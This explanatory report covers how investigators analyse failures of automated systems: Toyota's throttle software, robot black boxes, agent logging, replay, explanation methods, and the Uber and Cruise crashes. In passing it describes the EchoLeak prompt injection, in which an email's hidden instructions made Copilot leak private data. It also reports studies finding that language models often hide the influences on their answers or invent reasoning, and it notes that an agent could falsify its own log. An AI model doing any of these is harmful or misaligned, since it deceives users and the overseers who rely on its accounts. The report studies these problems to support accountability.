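NASA found a fault in one owner's accelerator pedal. A tin whisker, a tiny crystal that can grow from a tin surface, had caused a partial short circuit between two sensor signals. A whisker stays in the pedal until somebody takes the pedal apart, but a software fault can disappear when the driver turns off the engine. NASA noted that there was no way to capture the software's state before an event, and that the 2005 Camry's event recorder stored no data from before a crash.

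Michael Barr, a software engineer, examined the code on behalf of people suing Toyota. One of their cases concerned a 2007 crash in Oklahoma that injured the driver and killed her passenger. The 2005 Camry's main processor ran 24 programs, or tasks, at once. In *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr told the jury that one wrong bit in memory could stop a task without stopping the others. One task, which he called Task X, monitored the accelerator pedal and ran all five of the fail-safe modes that NASA had described. If Task X stopped, another task could hold the throttle open at its last setting. In one test, a car with its cruise control set to 68 miles per hour went past 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

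A second chip provided another defence. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), whose contributor had not seen the code, if the driver pressed or released the brake after Task X died, this chip would detect the inconsistency within about a fifth of a second and close the throttle. But Barr said that if the driver was already braking when the task died, even lightly, the chip would not act until the driver took their foot completely off the brake, which few people in a runaway car would do.

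NASA and Barr had different evidence:

| | NASA, 2011 | Barr, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The safety regulator | People suing Toyota |
| Time | About 9 months | About 18 months |
| Main processor's code | Yes | Yes |
| Second chip's code | No | Yes |
| Error correction in the main processor's memory | Believed present | Found absent |
| Use of the stack, a region of working memory | Told 41 per cent | Calculated 94 per cent |
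| Software's state at the time of a crash | No record | No record |

Barr, who was working for one side, is the source for what Toyota gave or told NASA, but NASA's own report does list error correction among the car's protections. According to the report, the software also protected throttle variables by keeping several copies, whereas Barr found only one copy of the throttle command itself.

Barr could not identify with certainty the specific defect behind the crash, because restarting the car "deletes" the evidence. He argued that software was a more likely cause than the alternatives. Photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, inspectors found no mechanical fault, and there was testimony that the driver had braked. *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013) reports that the jury found against Toyota, which settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

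Barr's work weakens NASA's conclusion, since NASA seems to have thought the car had protections that it lacked. It also shows how a fault could open the throttle and leave no trace. It does not show how often this happened on the road, and the complaint figures suggest that the electronic throttle did not make unintended acceleration much more common. If the second chip had logged dead tasks in memory that survived a restart, investigators could have checked whether Task X had stopped. In 2011 the U.S. Department of Transportation was considering a rule to require event recorders in all passenger vehicles. In 2026 NHTSA's standard still applied only to vehicles that had a recorder, although a safety group estimated that over 99 per cent did.

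### The ethical black box

In 2017 Winfield and Jirotka proposed a flight recorder for robots, which they called an ethical black box. It would record what the robot sensed and did, as well as the internal states of the robot's "ethical governor", the part that does its ethical reasoning. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), these states would let an investigator discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision.

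That is plausible if the governor consists of written rules. The log could show that the robot considered calling for help and that a privacy rule blocked the call. The nearest equivalent for a neural network would be a record of the output of every unit at every moment. An investigator could have that complete record and still not know why the robot did nothing.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft open standard for such a recorder, covering data from the robot's sensors and motors as well as its control decisions. The team later tested the idea with staged accidents. In one, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), a volunteer wearing a powered upper-body frame acted out an accident. Other volunteers then interviewed the wearer and witnesses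 and compared their testimony with the black box's data. The interviews matter because the data cannot show what the wearer was trying to do.

IEEE 7001, a standard completed in 2021 on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets separate levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and other expert advisers. A care robot that explains itself aloud but keeps no log might score high for users but low for investigators. A hospital buying robots could use the scale to specify the level it wants for each group.

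### What to record about an agent

Investigating a language-model agent requires a wider record, because much of what determines its behaviour lies outside the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, though the term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

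Suppose the hospital's appointment agent cancels a scan for a patient who had only asked for a later time. The table gives one possible explanation of each kind and the records that would help test it.

| Kind of factor | Possible explanation | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| System | An update to the scaffolding cut off the end of long messages | Change logs, and the scaffolding's inputs and outputs |
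| Contextual | The calendar wrongly showed no later times | The calendar's version, state and replies |
| Cognitive | The model took "I can't come at nine" as a cancellation | The model's full input, reasoning text and actions |

All three explanations end with the same cancelled scan, so an investigator could not distinguish them using only a log of the agent's final actions. More than one may be true. Ezell and colleagues say that their categories overlap, and they use the categories mainly to find possible remedies. They also warn that a model's reasoning text does not always match the reasoning that produced its action.

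EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, shows what public reports leave out. An attacker could make the assistant reveal private data by sending an email with hidden instructions, even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the problem, but public information does not show whether the model misidentified the instructions as the user's or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the details of the fix to diagnose the failure and judge whether the fix was adequate.

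### Why replay can fail

Replay means running a system again from a recorded state to see whether it behaves the same way. Replay worked for Ariane 5's inertial unit. To replay an agent's run, investigators need the same model version and settings, and tools in the same state.

Suppose the hospital asks in March why its agent cancelled a scan in January. The supplier may have replaced the model since then, the calendar has changed, and a website the agent read may have disappeared. If the log contains the tools' replies, investigators can feed them to the model again. But this works only while the agent repeats its original requests, because investigators have no stored reply to a different one.

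The model may also behave differently with exactly the same inputs. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score $z_i$, then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. A low temperature makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely, and at zero the program always picks the top one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that this makes the output repeatable in theory. But a temperature of zero removes only the randomness that designers choose, which *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes from randomness that comes from the computing system.

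Rounding is one source of the second kind. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. The order can depend on how many other users' requests the machine is handling. The differences are usually tiny, but if two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which one the program picks, and all the text that follows may then change too.

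*The Great Pretender* (2026) sent each of a set of prompts ten times to two of Anthropic's models at temperature zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If an agent took 20 steps and each matched independently at these rates, the whole run would repeat exactly in about 74 per cent of tries with Haiku and about one in 45,000 with Sonnet. These estimates understate how often the agent would repeat its actions, because a differently worded reply can still lead to the same action.

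*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation in probabilities was negligible for those near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Replay is therefore least reliable at the steps where the model came close to producing a different output, which may be the steps an investigator cares about most. Suppliers can remove much of the variation by fixing the order of the arithmetic, though this usually makes the model somewhat slower.

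### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. Providers, and the organisations that use the systems, must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Providers must also keep the technical documentation for ten years. After a serious incident, providers must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. Like the Act's other high-risk requirements, these duties do not apply yet.

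The Act lists minimum contents only for the logs of certain biometric systems that identify people at a distance. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match and who checked the result. The Act has no such list for the triage tool, so its provider might log scores without blood pressures and argue that this is enough. Six months may also be too short. For example, a rejected job applicant might not suspect discrimination until a year later, when other applicants compare their results.

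There are good reasons not to keep everything. An appointment agent's logs contain patients' messages, which may describe their illnesses, and each stored copy adds to the risk of theft. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. Companies may fear that sharing logs or code will reveal trade secrets or expose them to lawsuits.

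Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a limited period, and for longer if someone needs to investigate. They would set a longer initial period for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money. Published incident reports could contain edited logs, while investigators could ask for the full ones. Barr's secure room shows that outsiders can examine secret code without publishing it. Privacy is a stronger reason to limit who reads a log than to leave the inputs out of it. A hospital already stores blood pressures in its patient records, so the triage log could refer to the exact entry the network used.

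### What a sealed log can prove

Engineers can make a log tamper-evident with a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short code, or fingerprint. In practice, nobody can find different data with the same fingerprint. The computer calculates a fingerprint $h_i$ for each new entry $e_i$ from that entry and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. The operator could recalculate them all to hide the change, so an outside body should receive the latest fingerprint regularly, perhaps every hour. If anyone later changes an entry covered by that fingerprint, the recalculated fingerprint will not match the outside body's copy. The outside body holds only the fingerprints, so it does not need to see the patients' data.

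A sealed log can still contain false entries. Barr said the Camry's software could not distinguish a corrupted throttle command from a driver pressing the accelerator. A log of those commands could have passed every check for tampering and still wrongly shown that the driver pressed the accelerator. Similarly, if the triage integrator's code filled in a normal blood pressure without marking it as a substitute, the hospital would have a sealed record of a measurement that nobody took. The seal also cannot reveal an event that the software never logged.

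Investigators can catch some of these errors by comparing sources that do not depend on each other. A separate sensor on the accelerator could show that the driver's foot was off the pedal, and the blood-pressure monitor's own memory could show that nobody had used it that night. The calendar company's log can confirm which appointments an agent changed. The operator should also keep the agent's log where the agent cannot write to it, because an agent that can edit its own log could add a false entry before the computer seals the log.

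## Explaining one decision of a neural network after the fact

Suppose the hospital in the triage example kept everything, including the inputs, the frozen weights and the score of 4, and investigators get a 4 again when they rerun the network. They still can't tell from the weights why the network gave that score, but they can change the inputs and see how the output responds, or calculate how sensitive the output is to each input. Researchers have built dozens of methods on these two ideas. Investigators need an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output, and an explanation can be persuasive without being faithful.

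### Dividing a score among the inputs

Here is a toy version of the triage network. Its three inputs are each 1 or 0: a fast heart rate ($H$), a fever ($T$) and low blood pressure ($L$). It adds up urgency points:

$$f = 20 + 10H + 10T + 20\max(0,\, H+T-1) + 30L$$

The fourth term adds 20 points only if the patient has both a fast heart rate and a fever. Anyone with fewer than 70 points gets a 4. The man had both signs, and the integrator's code had filled in a normal blood pressure, so his total was 60.

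Feature attribution takes the difference between the output being explained and a reference output, and divides it among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed doing this with the Shapley value, the rule that divided responsibility for the misrouted train among Alice, Bob and Charlie. Here the reference could be a patient with none of the three signs, who gets 20 points. We switch that patient's inputs to the man's values one at a time, in every possible order. Each input's share is the average number of points that switching it adds.

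| Order | Heart rate adds | Fever adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate before fever | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Fever before heart rate | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The position of blood pressure in the order makes no difference here. In general, the method writes the output as a base value $\phi_0$ plus a share $\phi_i$ for each input:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

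For the man, this gives $60 = 20 + 20 + 20 + 0$. Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values divide an output in this additive form while meeting three requirements. The shares must add up to the output, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. With many inputs the exact calculation takes too long, so software usually estimates the shares.

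Attribution shows how much each recorded input moved the score away from the reference. In this case, it could mislead an investigator. Blood pressure gets a share of zero because the substituted value equals the reference value, so someone who looked only at the largest shares would overlook the one input that nobody had measured.

A different reference gives different shares. If the reference is a group of patients with no fever or fast heart rate, a fifth of whom have low blood pressure, the base value rises to 26 and the man's "normal" reading gets −6. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. Another assumption is how to treat an input as absent. One can replace it with values from the reference group or average over patients who match on the remaining inputs. The two approaches give the same result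 only if the inputs are independent.

Suppose the network does not use whether a patient came by ambulance, but patients who did often have low blood pressure. The replacement approach gives the ambulance no share, while the averaging approach gives it one because knowing about the ambulance changes the expected score. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attributions describe associations of this sort and show causal effects only under further assumptions, which studies rarely state.

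### Finding a change that alters the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. Finding such an explanation means searching for the smallest change to some of the inputs that alters the output while the rest stay the same.

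In the toy network, the man already has a fast heart rate and a fever, so only setting $L$ to 1 could raise his total. That gives 90 points, more than enough to avoid a 4. The counterfactual explanation is that he would have got a more urgent score if his recorded blood pressure had been low, even though the attribution assigned zero to that input.

Wachter and colleagues designed the method to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without anyone having to reveal the model's internal logic. They point out that the smallest change is not always the most useful, since some inputs are hard to change, and they often prefer to offer several different counterfactuals. Finding the smallest change also requires a measure of distance, because it isn't obvious whether £15,000 more income is a smaller change than five more years in a job.

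An investigator also has reason to look beyond the smallest change, because the man's true blood pressure may be far from the nearest value that changes the score. A counterfactual shows only what the network would have done with a low reading, not whether his blood pressure was low.

### Testing whether explanations are faithful

The usual explanation of an image network's decision is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. These maps often look sensible because they outline the relevant object, such as a bird or a tumour. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested them by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects what it learned should change.

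Maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without access to the network. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test. With Integrated Gradients, a bird was still visible, but the pattern of pixels counting for or against the answer no longer resembled the original.

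Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant to the label.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of this test depends on the task. When each picture contained more than one object and only one of them determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did. When a picture contains a single object, a map probably has little else to highlight, whatever the network's weights are. Investigators would therefore need to run the test on the network and the kind of picture in their own case.

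Different methods also disagree about the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met this problem. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. When the team showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, in 86 per cent of responses they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median correlation between the methods' rankings of the inputs was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They add that some disagreement is unavoidable, citing a mathematical proof that no attribution method can meet even a short list of reasonable requirements at once.

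Researchers have not settled these problems since. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning*, a series from the French data-protection authority, observe that no technique had achieved consensus after more than ten years of research. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (November 2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, showed that the tests of faithfulness also conflict, since two tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

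In an invented example, a network reads a triage note and gives sepsis a score of 0.9. It adds 0.6 if the note contains "shivering" or "rigors" (the medical word for shivering fits), and 0.3 if it contains "confused". This note contains all three words. One explanation of the score names "shivering" and another names "confused".

| Word named | Score with only that word left | Score with that word deleted |
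|---|---|---|
| "shivering" | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| "confused" | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when only the named word is kept, and comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when that word is deleted. "Shivering" does better on sufficiency, and "confused" does better on comprehensiveness. Deleting "shivering" changes nothing because "rigors" is enough without it, just as either arsonist's match was enough to burn down the forest.

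Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" leaves such choices open, so they have to depend on what the explanation is used for. They apply this to American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. They found that this setting justified only some of the choices in a procedure that a bank had proposed. For an accident investigator, deletion is closer to the but-for test, while sufficiency is more useful for predicting whether the same thing will happen again.

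### The obstacles behind a simulated crash

A car's controller makes thousands of decisions, and each one changes what its sensors detect next. Elimelech and colleagues therefore explain a whole crash instead of a single output. In their simulator, a neural network uses a laser scanner to steer a car along a track with circular obstacles. After a crash, their software removes some of the obstacles, reruns the simulation and checks whether the same crash happens. The explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash without the others.

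The method needed two additional rules. First, the explanation may include only obstacles that the car had sensed, because one further down the track can't have influenced the car. Second, a crash after a removal counts as the same crash only if the car hits the same obstacle as before, rather than avoiding it and hitting another.

With 10 obstacles there are 1,024 possible sets to try, and each extra obstacle doubles the number. The faster method first removes obstacles at random in a few hundred trial runs to estimate each one's degree of responsibility, which is 1 if removing that obstacle alone prevents the crash. The software then puts obstacles back, starting with the most responsible, until the crash recurs, and discards any that were not needed for the crash.

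The team tried this on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives medians, and the guided search includes 200 trial runs.

| Obstacles on the track | Obstacles in the explanation | Simulations, trying every set | Simulations, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

The guided search always found an explanation of the smallest possible size. It was worth using only on the more crowded tracks, because on the others its trial runs took more computation than they saved. When the software skipped the final step of discarding unnecessary obstacles, the median explanation size rose to between 5 and 7.5 obstacles.

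This measure of responsibility often produces ties. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, describe a crash that obstacles 7, 8 and 9 were enough to reproduce. Removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 or 9 would have prevented it, so all five had a responsibility of 1. The new version moves obstacles as well as removing them, and gives each one a responsibility of

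$$\frac{1}{1+d}$$

where $d$ is the size of the smallest change involving that obstacle that alters the outcome. Obstacle 8 now scored 0.90, because a slight shift was enough. Obstacles 9 and 7 scored 0.66 and 0.55, and obstacles 5 and 0 scored 0.38 and 0.36, so the three obstacles in the explanation came first. The team tested this in two simulators, with 100 crashes on each of 15 types of track, and the new ranking consistently needed fewer simulations than the old one.

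In the same example, the explanation consists of obstacles 7, 8 and 9 and leaves out obstacle 0, even though obstacle 0 passes the but-for test. The car crashes with only those three obstacles on the track, but if only obstacle 0 is removed, it presumably takes a different line and gets through. A sufficient set is useful for reproducing a rare failure and testing a repair. Finding out what would have prevented this particular crash requires the smallest set of obstacles whose removal prevents it. Elimelech and colleagues say this kind of set may be better suited to explaining failures, but they leave it to future work.

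The method treats the network as a black box, so investigators could use it on a manufacturer's secret controller if they had a way to run it. But they would first have to rebuild the accident accurately enough for the simulated car to crash in the same way. Both studies assume that only the surroundings vary and that the same scene always leads to the same path. On a real road, sensors are noisy, and removing a cyclist from the scene would also change how the van behind the cyclist drove. Even a perfect simulation would show only which objects mattered, not why the network steered towards obstacle 8.

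### A language model's account of itself

A language model's chain of thought, the text it writes as reasoning before it answers, can serve as an explanation of the answer. This record is convenient for investigators because it already exists when the investigation begins and is in plain language, but it is faithful only if the factors it mentions are the ones that produced the answer.

The usual test puts a hint about the answer in the question and checks whether the model's output mentions using it. Anthropic, following a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, ran this test on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek's R1. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) looks back at this work and cites an early finding that the outputs of reasoning models often mentioned the hint in less than 20 per cent of the cases where the models relied on it.

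The percentage depends on which cases one counts. *CRoS* (2026) uses only hints that point to a wrong answer, on questions the model gets right without help. Suppose a model answers 200 questions correctly without a hint, switches to the hinted answer on 80 of them when the hint is added, and acknowledges the hint's influence in 60 of those 80. Its score is 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent. The other 120 questions don't count, because nothing shows that the hint affected the answer.

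More recent scores are higher. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models and found that they acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 influenced cases. Rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Another language model judged what counted as an acknowledgement, and a second judging method gave some models scores eight to ten points higher and another a score nine points lower. Comparisons with the early figures are therefore rough, though the improvement looks too large to be explained by differences in judging alone.

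What an investigator finds also depends on whether they can read the model's reasoning or only its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer of one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4 per cent of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. In 11.8 per cent, it mentioned the hint in neither. The final answers alone would therefore have revealed the hint in about a third of the cases. This is a practical problem because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show outsiders only a summary of their newest models' reasoning.

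Checking whether a model mentions a hint is also a narrow test, because it covers only the one influence that the experimenter planted. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) examines more generally whether the information that determines the answer passes through the written reasoning or goes straight from the question to the answer. In the second case, the reasoning may be a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway. Researchers can test for this by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

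*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied a test of this kind to the individual reasoning steps of 16 leading models. DeepSeek's R1 needed 91 to 93 per cent of its steps on school mathematics, but only 40 per cent when it judged whether a text was positive or negative. General-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, needed fewer than 18 per cent. This fits the pattern *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) draws from earlier studies, that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the task right.

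Low necessity does not prove that the reasoning is false. If two steps make the same point, removing either one may not change the model's answer. The but-for test has the same problem with redundant causes. Some reasoning is invented, however. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model had made up plausible steps to support an answer it had been given.

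An investigator should therefore treat a chain of thought like a witness statement, as evidence that needs checking. If it mentions an influence, the investigator can test this by removing the influence and running the model again. If it doesn't mention an influence, that is weak evidence that the influence was absent. A later section describes how investigators check such accounts in real incidents.

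### Does trust need explanation?

Many people think nobody should trust a system whose decisions nobody can explain. An opaque network may do well in tests for a bad reason, such as having learned to recognise the hospital's scanner instead of the disease, and then fail elsewhere. On this view, only an explanation can show that its success will last.

The philosopher Alex John London rejected this argument as applied to medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder. They had good reason to use these drugs because patients who took them got better. London holds that well-tested accuracy can justify using an opaque diagnostic tool in the same way. He adds that medical theories about why a treatment ought to work have often been wrong, so a good explanation can't replace a trial.

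The comparison works best for a frozen network in a stable setting where people soon learn whether it was right. A tablet contains the same drug in every hospital, but the triage tool's accuracy depends on how each hospital fills in missing values. A single accuracy figure can also hide important differences between networks. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) compares two networks that predict when an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator, with accuracies of 86.5 and 87.1 per cent. Attribution showed that the slightly more accurate one gave more weight to age and gender, while the other relied more on things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths.

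McDermid and colleagues say that the attributions help a regulator ask the right questions. They do not conclude that the second network is fairer, since ignoring gender may leave bias in place or even make it worse. London could accept this use of attributions, because answering the questions would mean testing both networks on more patients of different ages and genders, and those tests would provide the grounds for trust.

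Explanations can also make people trust a system when they should not. Krishna and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which a supposedly interpretable model made people worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, warns that in computer security an AI agent's fluent explanation can take the place of evidence that its patch works. A saliency map that looks the same after someone has randomised the network's weights is no reason to trust the network, because the map would reassure a doctor just as much if the network were useless.

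McDermid and colleagues say that the explanation needed depends on who wants it and what for. A regulator deciding whether to approve a system needs to understand the whole model before anyone uses it. A clinician needs a reason for one prediction in time to act on it. McDermid and colleagues doubt that a running explanation would be much use to someone in an automated car, but think it may be worth choosing a type of network that investigators can analyse after a crash. They say investigators need to examine both the single output and the whole model, and could use Shapley values and counterfactuals for the output.

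This limits London's argument without refuting it. A patient can reasonably rely on a tool that is right 99 times in 100 without knowing how it works. But the accuracy figure doesn't help someone investigating one of the errors find out why it happened or how to prevent another.

Trust does not require complete understanding either. Dykstra thinks people can be accountable for a system they only partly understand if they state what they know and what they are assuming, keep evidence that others can inspect, record what remains unknown, and name someone responsible. They must also be able to intervene, and update all this when the system changes. In the triage case, the hospital could have recorded that the tool's accuracy figures assumed a measured blood pressure, and made someone responsible for checking that patients' blood pressure had been measured.

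McDermid and colleagues add that none of these methods can justify a decision, because they describe what the model did, not whether there was good reason for it. If the man's family ask why he waited two hours, even the most faithful attribution will show them only that his heart rate and temperature each added 20 points. They would also want to know why the integrator thought it safe to treat a missing blood pressure reading as normal, and only the people who made that choice can answer.

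## What investigators could and could not explain in automated-vehicle crashes

Automated cars use trained networks to recognise what their sensors detect. When one hits somebody, investigators face a harder version of the triage score problem, because the networks produce new outputs many times a second, other software acts on those outputs, and a person may be responsible for stepping in.

### Tempe, 2018

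On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The table follows the timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The first label in the table came from radar and the rest from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

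| Seconds before impact | Label the software gave her | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, by turns | Along that lane and standing still, by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
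| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

The car first detected the pedestrian from more than 100 metres away, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It based each prediction on the object's label and earlier positions. It generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it had been tracking her for three seconds, yet it treated her as a bicycle that had just appeared, so it did not detect that she was walking steadily across the road.

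The designers had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians who might intend to cross away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

The car planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later it no longer could. Because Uber had worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently for no reason, the software waited one second when only hard braking could prevent a collision. This gave it time to check the hazard or let the operator take over, but it waited without alerting the operator. If the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limits after that second, it would not brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact. In Tempe, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before hitting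 her at 39 mph.

Removing the one-second wait alone would have achieved little, even though it looks like the decisive mistake. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the wait began. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed more than a second to reach full braking. Ignoring any lag in the brakes, a rough calculation gives an impact speed of a little over 30 mph without the wait. After the crash, Uber removed the wait and let braking build up four times as fast. With both changes, the same calculation gives about 22 mph. To avoid her altogether within Uber's braking limit, the car would have had to act earlier, while the software was still changing its classification of her.

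The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British research centre, supported it. The same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

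### The operator and the company

According to its own data, the driving system was in control until 0.02 seconds before impact, when the operator disengaged it by turning the wheel. A camera inside the car showed her looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and for about five of the last six seconds before impact. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet through which operators reported problems to Uber. But the tablet's log showed no such activity, and records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time.

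The Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and found that Uber's poor safety management had contributed. Prosecutors later charged the operator. People are bad at watching for the failures of a machine that seldom fails, yet about five months before the crash Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Uber filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. In the few checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. Uber also had no safety manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

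Uber also had good reason to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators to watch for people doing so.

The investigation did not establish why the software labelled the woman a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. At one point the NTSB writes that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalking. But the NTSB also describes the system as able to recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks, though it lacked a rule about where they might go. The missing rule explains why the system predicted her path wrongly better than it explains why the system mislabelled her. Elsewhere the NTSB says only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system, and that Uber should have planned for mistakes.

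Investigators could have examined the labels further using methods for explaining single outputs. For example, they could have removed the bicycle from the recorded lidar data and rerun the software to see whether it then labelled her a pedestrian. The Board's report describes no such test. The Board also depended on Uber for the record of the labels. Investigators checked Uber's figures for the car's motion against Volvo's recording modules, but those modules had not recorded the labels.

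### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports but redacted much of Exponent's description of the software.

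The woman had entered a crosswalk against the signal as the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan approached side by side. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her at about 22 mph without braking. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed in front of the Cruise car, which began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her. It ran over her and stopped, then started moving again one-twentieth of a second later with her underneath.

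Exponent reconstructed the reasons for this second movement:

1. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that supplied the collision software could see little of the woman except a raised leg. The software therefore had the wrong position for her.
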